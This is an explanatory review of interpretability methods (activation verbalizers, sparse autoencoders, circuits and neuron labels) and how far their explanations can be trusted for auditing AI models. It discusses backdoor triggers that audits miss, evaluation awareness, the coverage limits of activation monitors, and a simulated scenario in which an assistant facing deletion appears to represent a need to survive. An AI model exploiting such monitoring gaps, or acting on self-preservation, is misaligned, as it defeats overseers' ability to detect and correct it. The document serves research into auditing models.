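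The two approaches do agree on broad concepts. In a test with 334 steering vectors for known concepts, a judge read eight texts about each vector and chose its concept from ten candidates. The judge was right 95.8% of the time with passages from the MAEM and 92.8% with explanations from a natural language autoencoder, which is not a meaningful difference. The autoencoder's high score is further evidence that it uses the names of broad concepts in their ordinary sense.

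Results for hidden triggers were more mixed. The team planted behaviours triggered by a particular word or number, and gave the MAEM the direction that detects the trigger. The trigger appeared in 69% of sampled passages when it was an ordinary word, such as "Norway", but never when it was a three-digit code. An auditor who found no trigger in the passages therefore could not conclude that the model had none.

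Running the target model also can't establish what an activation is used for. The MAEM named a topic 24% of the time when the prompt told the model to concentrate on it, and 57% of the time when the prompt told the model only to mention it. The team suspects that the method detects whatever the prompt has made prominent, whether or not the model is working on it.

In one of their own examples, an AI assistant in a simulated email exchange learns that the company will wipe it at 5 pm. The MAEM produced a passage about the threat of deletion and the need to survive from an activation at the colon of a timestamp. Running the target model once on this passage can confirm that it produces a similar activation, but can't show whether the original activation represented a plan to survive or the trace of several emails about a deletion.

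The score could also be exploited. The training has no KL penalty, and the team notes that a MAEM could find degenerate text that happens to align with the direction. They have not tested how much more training this would take.

### Audits and monitors in late 2026

Anthropic now uses internal evidence of this general kind in its published assessments. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, where an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. For awareness of being tested, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher. Among earlier models, the figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

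A score of 6 requires the readouts to connect the model's awareness of testing to a concrete choice it made, which is a processing-level claim. A mention of testing is not enough. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. A judge who reads that a model suspected a test, and then sees it behave well, may infer a connection that isn't there. Suppressing the suspicion and counting how often the choice changes would give a better estimate.

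Compute also limits what a monitor can do. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every position in a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider complete coverage impractical beyond roughly that length and rule it out for a large training run. A monitor built on such explanations can cover only selected positions, so it can miss a brief suspicion, as the 50-token samples did.

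In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that it had become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations. These methods can catch problems that someone reading the model's outputs would miss, but Anthropic's interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

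## Whether the methods used as checks give unique answers

When an explanation suggests something surprising about a model, researchers usually look for support from a second method, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in their case studies. This support is weak evidence if the second method could just as easily have supported a different explanation, so the checks need to be identifiable too.

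The most common checks use probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits. A probe predicts one property from activations, whether or not the model uses that property. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation from a few directions, called features, in a learned dictionary. People or language models then have to name the features. A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that reproduces some behaviour when it runs without the rest. Researchers try to work out what each part of the circuit computes.

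### Eighty-five circuits for one logic gate

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that pass the usual tests in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They call two explanations incompatible if both have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but differ about which algorithm it runs or where it runs it. One of their two searches for such explanations started with circuits. They ran every possible subset of the network alone and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, so that the gates' values always matched the activations. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average, or about 45,500 in total,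 not counting readings that merely swap 0 and 1.

The other search started with an algorithm and looked for places in the network that implement it. One can compute XOR as "at least one input is 1, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". When both inputs are 1, the first algorithm's two intermediate values ("at least one" and "both") are both 1, while the second's are both 0. To test whether the network runs a given algorithm, researchers copy the activations of chosen neurons from a run on one input into a run on another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm's would if they replaced the corresponding intermediate value. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 places in the network where one or the other passed this test perfectly, with each algorithm passing in at least one place.

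The totals somewhat overstate the disagreement. They count two circuits separately if they differ by one spare connection, or if they implement the same algorithm in different places, and neither difference matters to a reader who only wants to know the algorithm. But it is a real problem when two different algorithms both pass the checks. The network may well contain the intermediate values of both, in which case it would be wrong to call either one *the* algorithm.

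It is hard to predict from these results how many circuit readings a language model would have. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of readings from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training one network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, at least up to four gates. A language model is far larger but also performs far more tasks. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

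Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model, just as physicists can use either of two formulations of mechanics that give the same predictions. Uniqueness does matter when a circuit is used as evidence for an explanation. An auditor who finds a circuit that fits the explanation should search equally hard for one that fits a rival explanation, because in the small networks a search for a rival would often have succeeded.

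### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper by the group behind the XOR study, describes similar results in interpretability. The group ran 300 film reviews through BERT, a language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. Many components of its activations correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

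A standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, but a random network still passes on some information about which words it received, so a probe can probably pick up "terrible" even if the network doesn't represent sentiment. The paper also cites studies in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in random networks, and in which tests like those on the XOR network succeeded on random networks.

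The group proposes to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher first chooses a distribution $\mu$ of questions about the network, a set $\mathcal{E}$ of permitted explanations, and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. If $a(q)$ is the network's true answer to question $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ implies, the error of $e$ is

$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(a(q),S_e(q))\big].$$

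If several explanations in $\mathcal{E}$ share the lowest error, the task is not identifiable, and the researcher should report all of them. The researcher should also report how much the result varies between seeds and data sets, and compare the result with null models in which the claimed mechanism can't exist, such as a randomised network.

For a verbalizer, $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of texts of up to 500 tokens. Reconstruction training in effect uses only one question about each activation, namely what its numbers are. The answer that a text implies isn't fixed either, because the reconstructor supplies it and changes during training. Applying the proposal would therefore require a fixed reader, such as a language model that has never seen the verbalizer's output, and more questions, such as whether the target model's answer would change if someone removed a hint from the prompt. The test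 by Karvonen and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of prompt edits, comes close to this.

Null models take little compute to run on a trained verbalizer. One could give it a randomly rotated copy of the activation, or an activation from a different passage, and count how often a claim from the original explanation still appears. If the claim appears for the real activation and for none of 20 null activations, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. Activations from other passages are the stricter comparison, because a rotated vector is unlike the verbalizer's training data and may produce nonsense. Even this comparison only tests whether the claim depends on the activation, so it may not distinguish "Joseon" from "Ming". Both could pass, since neither would often appear for activations from a cookbook.

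Choosing between those two would require retraining the autoencoder from different seeds and warm starts. If the explanations from ten verbalizers all referred to an East Asian court, but six named Joseon and four named Ming, the results would support only an East Asian court of uncertain nationality. Sampling ten explanations from a single verbalizer can't replace retraining, because all ten would come from the same training run. For Gemma-3-27B, ten runs would occupy sixteen H100 processors for about fifteen days, which is expensive but feasible for a large company.

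### Dictionaries from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this kind of repetition with sparse autoencoders. They trained two on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder learned a dictionary of 32,768 features. An algorithm then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall.

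Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which adds it to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both vectors matched the same feature in an autoencoder trained with a different seed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, 42% of features were shared, and 30% were for Llama 3 8B with dictionaries of 131,000 features. When they trained autoencoders on Pythia with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so an auditor who trains one sparse autoencoder will miss some interpretable features.

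Paulo and Belrose also found a case in which agreement between sparse autoencoders probably came from their shared initialisation. Other researchers had matched features between neighbouring layers in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders whose developers had initialised them all with the same seed.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They suppose that a model builds every activation from a large set of $M$ directions, called atoms, and uses at most $K$ of them for any one input. Their first theorem assumes that the inputs are varied enough to cover the combinations of atoms, and that the atoms are distinct enough to tell which of them an activation contains. Under these ideal conditions, any other dictionary that describes the activations exactly is either the same up to the order of its entries or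 less efficient. In particular, a smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many directions for some inputs.

If a language's only word for a tree meant "tree beside a pavement", it would save a word whenever the two occurred together, but describing a tree in a field would take a second word to cancel the pavement. If trees and pavements often occur apart, separate words make descriptions shorter overall. Methods without this preference for short descriptions fail to give unique answers because their solutions can be rotated freely, and the preference removes that freedom.

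A real dictionary is too small to hold every atom. The second theorem, which the team calls the recovery principle, guarantees that a well-trained dictionary of size $m$ includes every sufficiently common atom. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs that contain atom $i$, the condition is

$$p_i\ge C\,T(m),$$

where $T(m)$ adds up the frequencies of all atoms beyond the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones.

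Peng and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. Of the features in the 4,096-feature autoencoders, 72.6% for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, the figure was at most 15%.

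The two studies mostly measure different things, though their results seem to conflict. Paulo and Belrose measure what share of a large dictionary reappears in another of the same size, while Peng and colleagues measure what share of a small dictionary reappears in a larger one. Seventy per cent of the small dictionary's 4,096 features is about 2,900, or 2% of the largest dictionary, whereas 30% of the Llama dictionary is about 39,000. Both results would occur if dictionaries had a stable core of features and a long tail that depended on the seed. Each team also found that the features that matched were generally its more common ones.

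The theory even allows the shared fraction to fall as dictionaries grow, as Paulo and Belrose observed. Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom is proportional to $1/i^2$. The number of atoms the theorem guarantees then grows as $\sqrt m$. A dictionary 32 times larger has about 5.7 times as many guaranteed atoms, so their share of the dictionary falls by the same factor. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees, so this example illustrates only the direction of the change, not its size.

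The remaining disagreement is about interpretation. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up activations, while Peng and colleagues hope that larger dictionaries will approach a true list. The matching tests can't settle this, because common topics in the training texts could make features stable whether or not the model is built from atoms. Common topics are unlikely to explain all of the overlap, though, given the poor result for principal component analysis. The studies also used different kinds of model, and Peng and colleagues' main test compared only the decoder vectors, which is a looser standard.

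Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that change between seeds contribute little individually to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, and that most respond to rare surface patterns in the text. But several unstable features together can span a small subspace that every seed recovers, so they aren't just noise. The rotation ambiguity remains within these subspaces because each seed divides them along different axes.

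For an auditor, this is reassuring about common concepts, such as the language of a text, but less so about rare ones. A model's internal representation that it is being tested is probably rarely active on the web text used to train many dictionaries, so a feature for it could easily be unstable. The auditor could train a second dictionary to find out, but would have to decide what counts as the same feature. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) distinguishes matching two features by direction from checking that removing either one has the same effect on the output. It leaves open whether features that pass the second check would also get the same label in both dictionaries.

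### Neurons as fixed units

In November 2026, two research teams argued for returning to units that nobody has to learn. A neuron here is one hidden unit in a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that processes every token position separately. If $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on input $x$, the MLP's output is

$$\sum_i a_i(x)\,w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is a fixed vector for that neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, stress that using neurons therefore takes no extra training and no labelled examples.

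Rotating the neurons would change what the network computes. In a simple network, each neuron receives a number and replaces it with zero if it is negative, so two neurons that receive (1, −1) output (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the neurons leave unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The outputs differ because the network applies this function to each neuron's number separately. The same argument applies to the smoother functions in current models. The trained weights therefore determine the neurons, apart from reordering and, in some networks, rescaling. Two auditors of the same model will study the same neurons, but two sparse autoencoders may give them different features.

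Researchers moved away from neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Cammarata adds that the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing.

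*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the company Goodfire, studies a larger Qwen model in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. A judge given a neuron's description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. The agents could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

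These numbers depend on the model and the measurement. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron in a large model is easy to describe, a complete account of one token could still involve hundreds of thousands of them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that the choice of texts matters and suggests trying nonsense, system prompts and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

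Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the Gospel writer John. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely, but an earlier automated description based on the inputs didn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time.

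Even with a fixed set of units, a researcher can label a neuron by its inputs or by its output. Output-based labels also depend on the tool used to produce them. Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change at one layer would affect the tokens the model later produces. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a newer version that gives less weight to groups of activations with poor readouts and filters out spurious tokens. It could therefore label the same neuron differently.

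*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of such labels. GPT-4 had labelled 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL and scored how well each label predicted the neuron's activity. The team tested 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. The neurons were active 64% of the time when a text contained what their label described, and the label fitted only 50% of the time when the neuron was active. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active for Wednesday but not for Thursday. The team also swapped neurons' activations between inputs and found little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their labels suggested.

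GPT-4's own scores did not predict which of these labels were accurate (the correlation was −0.1). Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a good score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score was based on five texts that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts will mention it, so the mistake will almost never affect the score.

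The newer descriptions are clearly better, and Tigges and colleagues also tested whether they predict a neuron's activity token by token. But the 95% figure comes from comparisons with random text, which would rarely expose the false "2001" either. Denamganaï found a similar gap when testing explanations, which worked well for picking out the right conversation but poorly for rejecting a false account of it.

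### What agreement between methods is worth

Suppose that a verbalizer reports some state, such as a suspicion of being tested, in 80% of cases where the state is present and 20% of cases where it is absent. A second method has the same rates. One positive report multiplies the odds that the state is present by 4. If the methods' errors are independent, two positive reports multiply the odds by 16. Now suppose that in half of all cases the second method gives the same answer as the first because of something they have in common, and otherwise answers independently. The factor becomes

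$$\frac{0.8\,(0.5+0.5\times0.8)}{0.2\,(0.5+0.5\times0.2)}=\frac{0.72}{0.12}=6.$$

The second method then adds much less than it seems to, and it would add nothing if it always gave the same answer as the first.

These rates are invented, but the methods do have much in common. A verbalizer and a sparse autoencoder trained on similar web text may both respond to the wording of a benchmark question and have the same difficulty with unusual prompts. A language model often names a sparse autoencoder's features, and Claude wrote the warm-start texts for Anthropic's verbalizers. If one model did both jobs, its tendency to describe artificial prompts as tests could appear in both the feature's name and the explanation. Using a second judge only partly removes this problem. *C²R* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's ratings of feature descriptions with GPT-5's and found correlations of 0.81 to 0.94, but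 two models from one company may well make the same mistakes. The paper's comparison with human raters is better evidence, since people are less likely to share a model's errors.

The auditor's own expectations can also connect the two methods. An auditor who reads an explanation and then searches a dictionary for a feature that fits it faces the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon experiment. If each of 131,072 features has a one in 10,000 chance of looking relevant by accident, about 13 will. The auditor should therefore predict, before searching, which feature will be active, at which tokens, and how removing it will change the model's behaviour.

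Agreement between methods is strongest as evidence when they tend to make different mistakes and the check could have supported a rival claim. A feature for East Asian history fits "Joseon" and "Ming" equally well, so finding it does not help decide between them. Reading the token that a neuron promotes would be a better check on a name, because it requires neither a trained dictionary nor a label written by a language model. A pattern is also more convincing than a single match. In a Claude model with a hidden motive, for example, verbalizer outputs mentioned reward-model bias only at the depth where an earlier study had found a feature for it.

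A check's failure to confirm an explanation is weaker evidence than a confirmation. If a sparse autoencoder has no feature for something an explanation mentions, the explanation may be wrong, or an autoencoder trained with another seed might have had the feature. The second possibility is serious for rare concepts, so the auditor should train a probe or run an experiment on the target model before rejecting the claim.
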